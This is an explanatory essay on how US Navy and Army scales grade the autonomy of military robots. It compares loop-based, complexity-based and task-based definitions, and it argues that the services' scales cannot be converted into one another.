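# Autonomy levels for military robots: why the US Navy and Army scales conflict, and the case for stating who is in control

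## What does it mean to call a military robot autonomous?

Military robots are vehicles and weapons that operate with no human aboard. Armed forces use them in the air, on land and under water for jobs such as watching a road, defusing a bomb or attacking a target. The robots differ widely in how much they do without a person. Some need an operator at the controls for the whole mission, while others need no further instruction after launch. Soldiers, engineers and lawyers all use the word "autonomy", which in its simplest sense means a machine's ability to perform a task without human input.

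Many organisations grade that ability with an autonomy scale, an ordered list of levels from a machine that does little or nothing alone to one that does everything alone. The US Navy and the US Army each have their own scale. Both draw on older terms, which people use loosely.

### Remote, automatic and autonomous machines

*Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) sorts uncrewed machines into remote, automatic and autonomous, according to where their decisions come from.

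Under remote control, also called teleoperation, a human steers the machine from a distance over a communications link. The PackBot, a small tracked robot, works this way. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, operators used PackBots to take samples and do simple repairs where the radiation would have killed a person. But the building's structure blocked the radio signal, and the fibre-optic cables that could have replaced it snagged on rubble (Edwards, in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*). Most military robots still depend on a link like this. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that three to six people operate a single small attack drone in Ukraine: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

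An automatic machine gives a fixed response to a defined trigger. A land mine, for example, explodes when pressure closes a switch, whether the pressure comes from a soldier or a farmer. Because the mine cannot interpret the situation, its behaviour is easy to predict.

Annett and colleagues use "autonomous" for a machine that senses its surroundings, evaluates them and selects an action in pursuit of a programmed goal, with no human in control at the moment of decision. Such a machine can also produce responses that nobody programmed in advance. There are fewer good examples than the talk about them suggests. Russia's V2U drone is probably the closest. CSIS calls it fully autonomous, but also judges that no country has fielded a machine that can take a goal and, on its own, plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it.

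Real machines mix these kinds. A remotely piloted aircraft may follow waypoints automatically on the way to the area its pilot chose, and an autonomous boat may receive new orders by radio every few hours. Annett and colleagues still count the aircraft as remote, because its automatic subsystems leave the human in charge of what it does. That rule is sensible, but it requires someone to judge which decisions matter most, and people will disagree about that.

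### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the human's role in the "loop", the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A human on the loop does not approve actions but can stop them, and a human out of the loop can do neither. Writers often call these three arrangements "semi-autonomous", "supervised autonomous" and "fully autonomous".

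Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has matched each position to weapons already in service (Scharre, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*). His example of a human in the loop is a fighter pilot who fires a homing missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot never sees the target or even an image of it. A computer reports a radar contact, and the pilot weighs its altitude, speed and identification signals before deciding to shoot. Some missiles then fly to a point in the sky, switch on a seeker and home in on whatever fits their parameters. The pilot cannot call the missile back. Scharre still counts the pilot as in the loop because a person chose that aircraft or group of aircraft and timed the shot so that the seeker would find nothing else.

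The ship-based Aegis and the land-based Patriot, both American air defence systems, can operate with a human on the loop. In their wartime modes they engage any incoming threat that meets set criteria, while operators watch and can shut the system down. Attacks can arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. But operators may not have time to intervene either, and Scharre notes that they may discover a malfunction only when the system fires at the wrong target.

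With the Israeli Harpy, the human is out of the loop. The Harpy is a one-way flying weapon that circles over a wide area, searches for enemy radars and dives into one that matches its criteria. The person who launches it knows roughly where the radars are, but not which one it will hit.

A pilot who fires a homing missile is in the loop when choosing the target and out of the loop once the missile is steering itself. A loop position therefore describes a human's part in one decision, and a machine that makes several decisions can have several loop positions at once.

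### The ten-level ladder

The oldest influential autonomy scale came from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate these vehicles' arms and sensors for tasks such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. Divers were close to their depth limits. Cameras and mechanical arms were improving, but murky water and signal delays made them hard to control manually. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs alone, so the practical course was to give the computer some of the work and leave the planning to the human.

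Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A human sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed, but does not steer it continuously. One example from the same period is a research arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To have the arm remove a nut from a bolt, the operator moved it through the task once and pressed a button to record each step: grip the nut, give it half a turn, pull. The operator also set a force threshold. If the arm met more resistance than that when it pulled, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm gave it another half turn and pulled again. Otherwise the nut was free and the arm stopped. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick, or halt the arm with a stop button.

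Sheridan and Verplank ranked the many arrangements between steering by hand and leaving the arm to its program on a scale of ten levels. Most later writers use the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the scale in 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and the human makes every decision and takes every action. At levels 2 to 4 the computer only advises. It lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then reports to the human always (level 7), on request (level 8), or only when its own rules call for a report (level 9). At level 10, in the wording Edwards quotes, "the computer decides everything and acts autonomously,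 ignoring the human."

The loop terms fit the middle of the ladder. A human at level 5 is in the loop and a human at level 6 is on it. From level 7 upwards, the human may be well informed but cannot prevent the action, which for a weapon amounts to being out of the loop.

Edwards concludes from level 10 that no armed force would ever want a truly autonomous system, since commanders do not field things they cannot control. That is hard to dispute for whole machines with minds of their own, but it looks wrong for level 10. Once armed, a land mine triggers itself, and the person who laid it has no say in when it explodes. Armies have used mines for a very long time. Scharre argues that armies tolerate them because a mine is simple enough to predict and the person who lays it knows where it is. Commanders therefore have a kind of control over a level 10 device, but the ladder omits it because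 its levels describe only what passes between human and computer at the moment of decision.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that one number cannot describe a task in which the computer does most of one part and little of another. They therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and graded the automation of each from low to high. In the fighter pilot's missile shot, radar and computer gather nearly all the information and do much of the analysis, so those stages score high. The pilot makes the choice, so that stage scores low. The missile flies and homes by itself, so execution scores high. On a single ladder, the shot would have to be a 5, a 9 or some average that describes no part of it, which could hide the important fact that a human picked the target.

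However, four grades no longer form a single scale. Suppose one weapon is highly automated in analysis but barely automated in choice, and another is the reverse. Neither is more autonomous than the other until somebody decides which stage counts for more.

### Scharre's three dimensions

Even the four-stage version measures only how work is divided between a human and a computer, and people who say "autonomous" often mean something else. Scharre (2015) begins *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* by observing that "autonomous robot" can bring to mind a household vacuum cleaner or the killing machine from the Terminator films. He attributes the confusion to three separate ideas that share one word: the human's relation to the machine, the machine's complexity, and the task it performs.

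Loop positions describe the human's relation to the machine, while complexity concerns what happens inside it. People tend to call simple machines, such as tripwires, toasters and old mechanical thermostats, "automatic", and machines that follow many rules, such as programmable thermostats, "automated". Some keep "autonomous" for machines that learn, or whose behaviour nobody could have predicted by reading the code. These words have no clear borders, and two competent engineers can label the same device differently.

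The task matters because a machine can do many things, some more dangerous than others. A self-driving car finds its own way to an address, but the passenger chooses the address. Scharre holds that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, similarly argue that autonomy in particular functions does not make a newer AI system autonomous as a whole. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, also ties its definitions to one task, selecting and engaging targets.

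A mine and a large remotely piloted aircraft show why a single scale cannot cover all three ideas. The US Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle can take off, land and fly from point to point on its own, while a human oversees the flight and makes the mission-level decisions without manually flying it. The table compares the mine and the Gray Eagle with some of the other machines.

| Machine | Human's relation to it | Complexity | Task |
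|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Out of the loop once started | Very low | Browning bread |
| Land mine | Out of the loop once armed | Very low | Exploding under whoever steps on it |
| Harpy | Out of the loop once launched | Moderate | Finding and destroying radars |
| Patriot, wartime mode | On the loop | High | Shooting down incoming threats |
| Gray Eagle | On the loop for flying, in the loop for mission decisions | High | Surveillance and strike |

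The mine ranks above the Gray Eagle by how little say the human has once the machine is running, but far below it by complexity. A ladder needs a single order, in which any two machines are either level or one is higher, and no single order can agree with both rankings. Someone could force one by assigning weights, say by counting the human's absence twice as heavily as complexity, but nothing about the machines determines what the weights should be. Another difficulty is that the toaster matches the mine in both the loop and complexity columns, yet nobody would want the same safety rules for the two machines.

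The Harpy shows in another way that a weapon's complexity is separate from the control people have over it. Scharre points out that its technical design may differ little from that of an ordinary missile that homes in on radars. The Harpy stays up longer and probably has a wider field of view. The main difference is that a person launches the ordinary missile at a radar already chosen, but launches the Harpy to search for one. An engineer could easily give both the same grade for complexity, though a lawyer would put them in different categories.

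Even careful specialists classify missile defence systems differently. Annett and colleagues list interceptors as automatic machines because they respond to defined inputs within programmed bounds. Scharre describes Aegis and Patriot in their wartime modes as supervised autonomy because they fire without waiting for approval. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is based on the machine's complexity and the second on the human's role.

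Scharre calls his dimensions independent, which is true conceptually, since knowing a machine's loop position does not tell you how complex it is. In practice they are related, because removing the human from a hard task usually requires a more capable machine. For example, Scharre's 2015 survey judged that undersea vehicles, which meet few obstacles, could already carry out missions without direct supervision, while ground vehicles could not yet cross cluttered terrain without a link to an operator. A scale that mixes the dimensions can therefore seem sound for years if everyone applies it to similar machines doing similar work, but it fails in cases like the mine.

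How far a machine can travel and how long it can search also seem to matter in their own right, and they do not fit easily under relation, complexity or task. Russia and China both have a sea mine, the PMK-2, that releases a target-tracking torpedo when a ship passes, instead of exploding where it lies. Scharre distinguishes it from ordinary mines because it has more freedom to manoeuvre, even though both are meant to sink ships and neither has a human in the loop.

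### One word for different machines

The word "autonomous" causes trouble for a military mainly because the people in it disagree about what it measures. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a push to put AI into weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the range of existing usage confirms that disagreement.

The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) uses "autonomous" in the broadest sense. Its committee wanted to avoid a long debate about how much intelligence a vehicle needs to count as autonomous, so it covered every relevant vehicle with no human aboard. That included the Predator, although a crew on the ground flew it by remote control. Edwards takes the narrowest view. He goes back to the word's Greek root, "self-governing", and argues that no system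 which a human has programmed or sent on a mission can correctly be called autonomous. By that definition, no system in any arsenal is autonomous, including the V2U.

The services will soon have to use the word "autonomous" with one another more often. In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of it. By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In such a command, a naval officer could offer an "autonomous" vehicle, meaning a boat with nobody aboard that a sailor steers by radio, to an Army officer who expects a vehicle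 that will finish its mission after losing radio contact.

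## How have the US Navy and the US Army graded their robots?

The US Navy and the US Army each had two scales for grading a robot's autonomy. The Navy's scales were published two years apart, and each used a different set of three grades. The Army had one scale of eleven levels from 2002 and another of ten levels from 2003. In each service, advisers wrote one scale and people planning new equipment wrote the other. None of the four was doctrine, the official guidance on how a service's forces fight.

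### Scripted, supervised and intelligent vehicles

The older naval scheme comes from the 2005 study by the National Research Council, a body of scientists and engineers that advised the US government. Its committee classed uncrewed vehicles and weapons as scripted, supervised or intelligent.

A scripted system follows a plan that people load before launch. The committee's examples are smart bombs and guided weapons, which have no contact with a human after release.

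A supervised system automates some or all of its planning, sensing, self-monitoring and communication, but it relies on people over a communications link to make decisions, interpret sensor data, diagnose faults and coordinate with other systems. The committee put most uncrewed vehicles of its day in this group. The Predator, with its crew on the ground, is a clear example.

In an intelligent system, software does those four jobs. The committee did not think uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles had reached this level by 2005. The closest example in its study is NASA's Deep Space One probe, which ran a program called Remote Agent for several days. The program used models of the probe's hardware to detect and diagnose failures, and then drew up new plans. A planner of this kind could take hours to produce a large plan, a delay that matters less in deep space than in a sea battle.

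In a fleet experiment in April 2003, the Navy tested an undersea vehicle that used intercepted signals and video to find, map and avoid threats on the surface. The vehicle reported the type and position of each threat to a submarine, and the submarine gave it targets to search for and verify. Its software interpreted what its sensors picked up, but people made the larger decisions, so it falls somewhere between supervised and intelligent.

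The order of the three types, from scripted to intelligent, makes sense only as a ranking of how sophisticated the software is, which is closer to what Scharre calls complexity. A ranking by how much each machine does without a human would put the scripted smart bomb above the supervised Predator, because the bomb needs nobody after release, while a supervised vehicle needs people throughout its mission. People also stay in the loop when a system is "intelligent". The committee expected humans to set objectives and rules of engagement, and to authorise the use of weapons, even in highly autonomous systems.

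The committee called these categories types and used "level of mission autonomy" for a separate measure, mission complexity multiplied by degree of autonomy, which it put on a scale of 1 to 10. Mission complexity is the number of different things the vehicle and its operators can do between them, such as searching for targets, following terrain or flying in formation. Degree of autonomy is roughly the percentage of that work the vehicle handles with no direct human involvement at the time.

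Multiplying complexity by the degree of autonomy can give very different machines the same score. The committee's extreme cases were a thermostat, which is 100 per cent autonomous at one very simple task, and a crewed fighter, which performs many hard tasks but leaves only a few low-level ones to an autopilot. Suppose the thermostat gets 1 out of 10 for complexity and the fighter gets 10, and that the fighter's automation covers a tenth of its work. The thermostat then scores 1 × 100% = 1, and the fighter also scores 10 × 10% = 1. These figures are invented, since the committee sorted complexity only into low, medium and high, but any product of the two quantities has the same weakness.

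The measure makes more sense as a tool for designers. The committee wanted the Navy to treat autonomy as something it could trade against range, stealth or cost. A vehicle that replans quickly can achieve as much on a short trip as one that replans slowly does on a long trip. More autonomy also reduces the need for communications but requires more computing and better sensors on board. The committee was an outside adviser, and the Navy and Marine Corps were free to ignore its advice.

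### The Navy's plan for robot boats

The Navy's own plan for uncrewed boats, *The Navy Unmanned Surface Vehicle (USV) Master Plan* (U.S. Navy, 2007), defined three different grades "for the purposes of this Plan": manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous operation. The office that bought equipment for coastal and mine warfare commissioned the plan to guide the boats' development until 2020. The plan also recommended that the Navy build up to full autonomy in stages called crawl, walk and run. The table combines the definitions with the stages.

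| Grade | Who decides | Contact with the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (crawl) | A person controls the boat all or nearly all the time | Continuous | SPARTAN, an inflatable boat that an operator steered by remote control in the Persian Gulf |
| Semi-autonomous (walk) | The boat handles tasks such as piloting and avoiding collisions, but a person must approve major decisions such as firing | Periodic | The planned boat for destroying sea mines |
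| Autonomous (run) | The boat makes its own decisions from launch to recovery | Only when the mission requires it | None in service |

The Navy had long used manual boats. In 1946 it used drone boats to collect radioactive water after the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. In the late 1960s it fitted several 23-foot fibreglass boats with remote control and sent them to sweep mines south of Saigon.

The plan for destroying mines shows how the middle grade would work. An uncrewed boat waits near a suspected mine and releases a small explosive device, which travels to the mine under its own power. The device sends a sonar picture and a visual image back to the ship, where someone checks that the object is a mine. The officer in charge then decides whether to let the device fire.

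Under the planners' definition, a semi-autonomous boat consults its operator when told to, or when its own awareness of the situation calls for it, for example to get permission to fire. This is demanding because the boat has to recognise when it has reached a decision it may not make alone. If it fails to do so, it will not make contact, and an operator who hears from it only periodically may not notice.

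The planners did not consider the top grade, fully independent operation, feasible in the near future for many of the missions they had in mind. They expected armed boats to need a human in the loop at first. Anti-submarine warfare was a possible exception, because bystanders are less likely to be in the way. The planners suggested that the Navy could announce and mark out a "kill box", much as it already does with a minefield, and let boats release weapons there on their own.

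In grading its robotic boats, the Navy was mainly concerned with communications. Its first overall recommendation was to "wean from the bandwidth", because steering many boats by remote control would overload military networks. It proposed measuring autonomy by how often a boat interacts with its operator and how complex those interactions are. The two measures can give conflicting results, for example when one boat sends a simple query every minute and another sends a difficult question every six hours.

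The planners also used terms inconsistently, calling the upper two grades semi-autonomous and autonomous in the definitions but "semi-automatic" and "automatic" in the description of the stages. Annett and colleagues reserve "automatic" for machines that give fixed responses, so to them a boat that runs its own mission would be nearly the opposite of automatic. More usefully, the planners expected most operations to be "some combination of these three modes". A boat could be autonomous on the way out, semi-autonomous while searching and manual when it comes alongside the ship.

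The head of the purchasing office approved the plan, which makes it programme guidance, meant to shape what the Navy bought rather than how crews fought. According to MarineLink's *Navy Release USV Master PLan* (2007), the Navy released it so that companies, universities and foreign partners could design equipment to fit the plan.

It did not settle the Navy's vocabulary. Five years later a panel of outside experts interviewed more than 80 specialists for the Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012). The panel reported that definitions of autonomy varied widely and that people in the Navy disagreed about what autonomy could and should do. It chose not to write its own definition, because it thought each community's view was useful in that community's field.

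The panel still had to describe particular machines. It called ocean gliders, slow undersea vehicles that collect data for long periods, fully autonomous, and BAMS, a large uncrewed aircraft for watching the sea, semi-autonomous, although it considered systems like BAMS quite sophisticated. A glider has an easy job in calm surroundings and can do nearly all of it alone, while BAMS works in a more complex environment and needs people for more of its mission. The labels are reasonable to a reader who knows each machine's job, but a reader who doesn't could conclude that the glider is more advanced.

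### Two Army ladders

The Army's acquisition office asked the Army Science Board, an independent group that advises the service's leaders, how soldiers should interact with robots. The board's panel was worried about accidents. It cited the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, as cases where carelessly designed interactions between people and complex machines had led to catastrophe. The panel reasoned that nobody could design the soldier's part without first knowing what the robot could do. To make discussion of the robot's abilities more rigorous, Mulgaonkar, Dobbs and colleagues (2002), in *Ad Hoc Study on Human Robot Interface Issues*, defined eleven levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 10.

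The other scale belonged to Future Combat Systems, an Army programme to develop a networked family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant Colonel Warren O'Donell presented it to the National Research Council committee in April 2003, and the committee printed it in full. (The credit line places O'Donell in the Navy, probably by mistake, because it names an Army office.) The two scales are easy to confuse because both come from the Army and both end at 10. The table shortens their wording and puts the Science Board's example machines in brackets.

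| Level | Army Science Board, 2002 | Future Combat Systems, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual remote control (Panther, Mini-Flail) | No level 0 |
| 1 | Simple automation | Remote control: an operator steers using the robot's driving sensors |
| 2 | Automated tasks and functions (Hunter drone) | Remote control, with the robot also reporting its condition and position |
| 3 | Scripted mission (Shadow and Predator drones) | The robot steers itself along a path planned for it, with operator help |
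| 4 | Semi-automated mission with simple decisions (cruise missile) | The robot follows a leader and adjusts its path to its surroundings, as in a convoy |
| 5 | Complex mission, with reasoning specific to it | The robot avoids hazards on open, rolling ground, with significant operator intervention |
| 6 | Adapts to changes in the mission | The robot recognises objects and gets past obstacles on open ground, at limited speed and with some help |
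| 7 | Reasons across several missions | The robot combines its sensors to cross complex terrain, at limited speed and with some help |
| 8 | Human-like autonomy in a mixed team | Similar robots share data and coordinate at full speed in complex terrain, under supervision |
| 9 | Robot team with a robot leader | Robots with different goals plan and carry out missions together, with little supervision |
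| 10 | "Autonomous conglomerate" | Full autonomy: the robot plans and acts to meet set objectives, using data from the whole battlefield |

The Panther, a remotely controlled vehicle that checked cleared minefields in Bosnia, was at the bottom of the Science Board's scale. Its operator watched it and sent it low-level commands. The board put the XUV, an experimental scout vehicle, at level 3 or 4. The XUV could drive to a place, gather information and find its way back without further control. The board knew of no machine at level 9 or 10, and compared those levels to the "droids" of science fiction.

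Levels 5 to 8 have no example machines, but the panel imagined a robot mule for the years after 2010. The mule would carry supplies, talk with the soldiers it served and ask their permission before leaving to refuel. It might belong at level 8, because soldiers would deal with it much as they deal with one another.

The Predator's placement is odd because a ground crew flew it by remote control, yet the panel's chart puts it three levels above remote control, at the level for scripted missions. Perhaps the panel was grading the aircraft's ability to follow a programmed route. More broadly, the chart's levels rise with complexity, capability, flexibility and adaptability, and also with trust, independence and freedom from intervention, but these qualities do not always increase together. A cruise missile, for example, gets less human intervention in flight than many more adaptable machines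 do.

The Future Combat Systems scale is narrower and easier to apply, because its first seven levels are almost entirely about driving. At levels 1 and 2, a person steers. At levels 3 and 4, the robot follows a path or a leader. From level 5 to level 7, the terrain becomes more difficult and the operator helps less. Coordination between robots is included only from level 8.

The emphasis on driving reflects the main technical problem of the time. A ground vehicle has to tell tall grass from a rock and notice a ditch before it drives in. The Science Board estimated that robots like the XUV could cross country at about 10 miles an hour by day and 5 by night, while the programme needed 40 and 25.

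This scale also gives no example machine for its upper levels, but the XUV fits several of the lower ones. In one planned demonstration it was to follow waypoints 500 metres behind another vehicle, at 30 kilometres an hour on roads and 15 off them, which suggests level 3 or 4. Using only its own sensors, it could plan a way around obstacles five metres wide, but an operator had to intervene about six times per kilometre. This performance suggests level 5. A vehicle's level therefore depends on what it is doing, although the scale appears to grade the vehicle itself.

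The engineers behind the Army's robotic convoy work used a more informative measure, the number of operator interventions per kilometre, which they wanted to cut from six to one. Two testers can count interventions and get the same answer, but it is much harder for them to agree on a phrase like "some operator help". The count means little without a description of the terrain, and it doesn't measure how serious each intervention was, but a commander can use it to judge how much attention the robot will need.

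The ten levels do not cover weapons. Level 9 includes sharing information about targets, but no level specifies who decides to shoot. A robot could move from level 1 to level 8 by becoming a better driver while a soldier kept full control of its gun. An engineer could also give a level 1 robot a gun that fires by itself, and the robot would stay at level 1. The Navy's 2007 planners at least included permission to fire in their definition of semi-autonomous.

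Even the definition of full autonomy is unclear. The ladder's description of a level 10 robot's capability includes operator oversight, worded as it is at level 9, while the example beside it has no supervision. The most likely explanation is a copying error, but a contractor asked to build a level 10 robot would need to know whether the description or the example is right.

The Science Board's scale was advice, and a disclaimer at the front of its study distinguishes the panel's views from the Army's official position. The ten-level scale was programme guidance for one set of vehicles, and it lost that purpose when the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009.

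### Autonomy as something people grant

The Army's next major statement on the subject had no numbered levels. In *Lethality expert*, Vergun (2015) reported on a talk by Lieutenant Colonel Matt Dooley, who said the Army had no doctrinal manual devoted wholly to robotics. Dooley described the coming Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) Strategy as new doctrine and expected it in January 2016. The article, published by the Army's news service, at one point instead expands RAS as "Robotic Anti-Armor System".

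The Army published the strategy in 2017. The U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command's *Army RAS Strategy* (2016), a public draft from that September, explains the thinking behind it. The draft is marked "predecisional", so it was not binding, and it reads more like an investment plan than doctrine, with goals for 2016–2020, 2021–2030 and 2031–2040.

The draft defines autonomy as the "level of independence that humans grant a system" for a given task in a stated environment. The ladders grade what a robot is able to do, but under this definition autonomy also depends on what people allow. A commander could let a robot truck drive itself on a closed road but not in a village, and its autonomy would change even though its software stayed the same. The definition also requires a task and an environment, which the ladders often leave out.

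The command then listed four steps towards autonomy: tethered robots, wireless remote control, semi-autonomous functions and full autonomy. It judged that most of the Army's ground robots and drones in 2016 were between wireless remote control and semi-autonomy. The first two steps fit the definition poorly. Replacing a cable with a radio lets a robot travel farther, but the operator still makes the same decisions and has granted the robot no more independence.

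The command wanted every robot to have a human either in the loop, as with lethal systems, or on the loop, as with automated vehicles. In both cases it wanted human judgement behind the critical decisions. It also expected some abilities to mature before others, so it recommended vehicles that can run with or without a crew, letting people handle the tasks the software could not yet do.

Convoys show how much the meaning of "full autonomy" had changed since 2003. In the near term, robot trucks would follow a lead truck carrying soldiers. Between 2021 and 2030, the Army would take the soldiers out of the lead truck, and the draft calls this "full autonomy". The Future Combat Systems scale put convoy driving at level 4. Removing the last driver would raise the grade, but the convoy would still be far below level 10, where a robot plans its own actions with data from the whole battlefield.

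### The reorganisations of 2025 and 2026

Since then both services have changed who buys and develops their robots. In the Navy, one command had long been responsible for vehicles on and under the water and another for aircraft. On 3 September 2025 Navy Secretary John Phelan signed a memo creating several posts and offices for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SECNAV moves to consolidate Navy’s unmanned offices, pauses ‘all’ robotic contracting activities*. Phelan paused most new contracts and purchasing decisions for such systems during a 30-day review and wanted the new offices to start work within 90 days. The memo left it unclear whether the two commands would have to merge their programmes.

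The Navy reorganised again less than a year later. On 5 August 2026 Acting Secretary Hung Cao put the development, requirements and purchasing of these systems under one manager, a model the service first used for submarines. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) attributes slow deliveries to years of fragmented requirements and purchasing. It describes no plan to give boats, submarines and aircraft one set of terms, though a single manager who sets requirements for all three would be well placed to do so.

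The Army followed on 1 October 2026, when Acting Secretary Adam Telle ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to a memo from Telle reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026). Telle also wanted one executive to oversee purchases of autonomous equipment, and told the Army to build autonomous capability into at least six kinds of formation, including aviation, armour and supply. The priorities for the year included autonomous artillery and missile units, combat vehicles, supply boats and machines for breaching obstacles.

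The command's first job is to develop units for a corps, a formation of several divisions. *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (Lawrence, 2026) lists autonomous fires and watercraft units, along with formations for armoured reconnaissance, breaching and aerial surveillance. Another formation will pair crewed helicopters with drones, keeping people involved throughout, so that pilots can use the drones' sensors to find targets beyond the horizon. "Autonomous" in the command's name therefore covers machines that work closely with a crew and others that may one day work alone, so it does not identify a level on either of the Army's old scales.

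Neither the Navy's August announcement of its reorganisation nor the two accounts of the Army's mentions an autonomy scale, and nothing in them revives the schemes of 2002 to 2007. Either service could still have a scale in an internal instruction or a contract. For weapons, both must follow Directive 3000.09.

In the Army, a new kind of specialist, the robotics technician, will do some of the explaining. These technicians will advise commanders on how best to use autonomous systems in operations, according to *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026). The first class graduated in October 2026, and the Army will send some graduates to experimental units that the new command supports.

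## Why can the Navy and Army scales not be converted into each other?

Converting between the Navy and Army scales requires a rule that matches each grade on one to a grade on the other. The National Research Council's committee, which described the Navy's three types and printed the Army's ten levels in the same chapter, found it difficult to match the middle levels of different scales one to one. It blamed the habit of putting autonomy on a single line and the different concerns of the groups that created the scales.

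### What each scale measures

The Navy sorts vehicles into three types by where judgement comes from during a mission. A scripted vehicle relies on a preloaded plan, a supervised one on people over a communications link, and an intelligent one on its software. The ground or water the vehicle crosses does not affect its type.

The Army's scale for Future Combat Systems ranks robots by how well they perceive, drive and cooperate. It mentions people mainly in phrases such as "some operator help". Most levels don't depend on whether the robot could carry on if the help stopped.

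The two measures often rise together, since a robot that perceives more usually needs less help. On its own chart, the committee plotted the share of the mission that well-known vehicles handled without people against the complexity of the mission. The positions were estimates, but the Predator, the Global Hawk surveillance drone and several others fell close to a straight line. An officer who dealt only with vehicles like these could make a rough conversion table that worked.

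But the committee thought the line reflected how designers had been working, and that designers could build useful machines that don't fall on it. One example is a machine that does a simple job with no help, and this kind of machine causes most of the difficulty in converting one scale into the other.

### Four machines on both scales

The undersea vehicle in the table is based on REMUS, an 80-pound survey vehicle that bomb-disposal teams used to look for mines in the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003. An operator enters waypoints on a laptop and the vehicle follows them. According to the National Research Council, digital messaging by sound was still a planned improvement. The Navy's version was officially "semiautonomous," which is not one of the three types.

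The bomb-disposal robot is a PackBot with a person driving it. The other two examples are hypothetical. One is a patrol boat that avoids collisions by itself while a person decides what it should investigate. The other is a team of ground vehicles that share data and coordinate their movements while soldiers supervise them and interpret their pictures. The table also includes the Navy's 2007 grades for robot boats because they give different results from the 2005 types.

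| Machine | Navy types, 2005 | Navy boat grades, 2007 | Army ladder, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea vehicle on a preset route, no link | Scripted | Autonomous, if contact with the operator is the test | 3 |
| PackBot, driven remotely | Supervised, at a stretch | Manual | 1 or 2 |
| Patrol boat that avoids collisions | Supervised | Semi-autonomous | About 5 or 6 |
| Cooperating ground vehicles | Supervised | Semi-autonomous | 8 |

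The undersea vehicle is the hardest to place. It fits level 3 on the Army scale because that level is for an "external preplanned mission", but the level also assumes some operator help, which nobody can give to a vehicle out of contact. Like the Army's scale for ground robots, a drone scale by Air Force researcher Bruce Clough ranks a preplanned mission above remote control. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) describes Clough's scale, which puts radio-controlled drones at level 0 and drones that fly a preplanned mission at level 1.

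Some people would not grade the undersea vehicle at all. *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013) quotes a 2011 Pentagon roadmap that classifies fully preprogrammed machines as automatic, not autonomous, even if they adjust their own rudders to stay on a GPS path.

The PackBot fits the Navy types badly because none of them is for remote control. The closest type is "supervised", since the robot depends on human judgement sent over a link. But a supervised system automates some of its work, while a PackBot with a person at the controls automates very little.

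The patrol boat's Army level is only an analogy, because the Army scale was not written for use at sea. Level 5 is about avoiding hazards on open, rolling ground, and level 6 adds recognising objects and getting past obstacles. A boat has to do similar things around buoys and other vessels. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) warns about this kind of reuse, because levels written for one environment may not clearly map onto another.

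The ground team is hard to classify for the opposite reason. It fits the Army's level 8 well, but coordination is only one of the jobs software does in an intelligent system, and soldiers still do much of the rest. The committee gave no rule for work divided this way, but "supervised" seems the better description as long as people interpret the vehicles' sensor data.

### Does the order ever reverse?

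The Navy and Army scales seem to rank the PackBot and the undersea vehicle in opposite orders. This is weak evidence that the scales can't be converted into each other, because the PackBot only just qualifies as supervised. If the Navy types run upwards from scripted to intelligent, the PackBot ranks above the undersea vehicle. The Army scale puts the PackBot at level 1 or 2 and the undersea vehicle at level 3.

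A cruise missile and a Predator make a better comparison, because the groups that wrote the scales made most of the placements. On the Navy's scale, the National Research Council's committee counted guided weapons as scripted, and the Predator is supervised. The Army's older scale, from the Army Science Board, puts the Predator at level 3 and the cruise missile at level 4. The Predator therefore ranks above the missile on the Navy's scale and below it on the Army's. The Army Science Board also calls level 3 "scripted mission", so "scripted" describes the Predator on the Army's scale but the missile on the Navy's.

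One reversed pair is enough to rule out any conversion that preserves order. If the Navy types are numbered 1 to 3, the missile is type 1 and the Predator is type 2, but the missile is at Army Science Board level 4 and the Predator is at level 3. Any conversion would therefore have to give the higher Navy type the lower Army level. Adding half-levels or spacing the numbers differently cannot fix this, because the missile would still be below the Predator on the Navy scale and above it on the Army scale.

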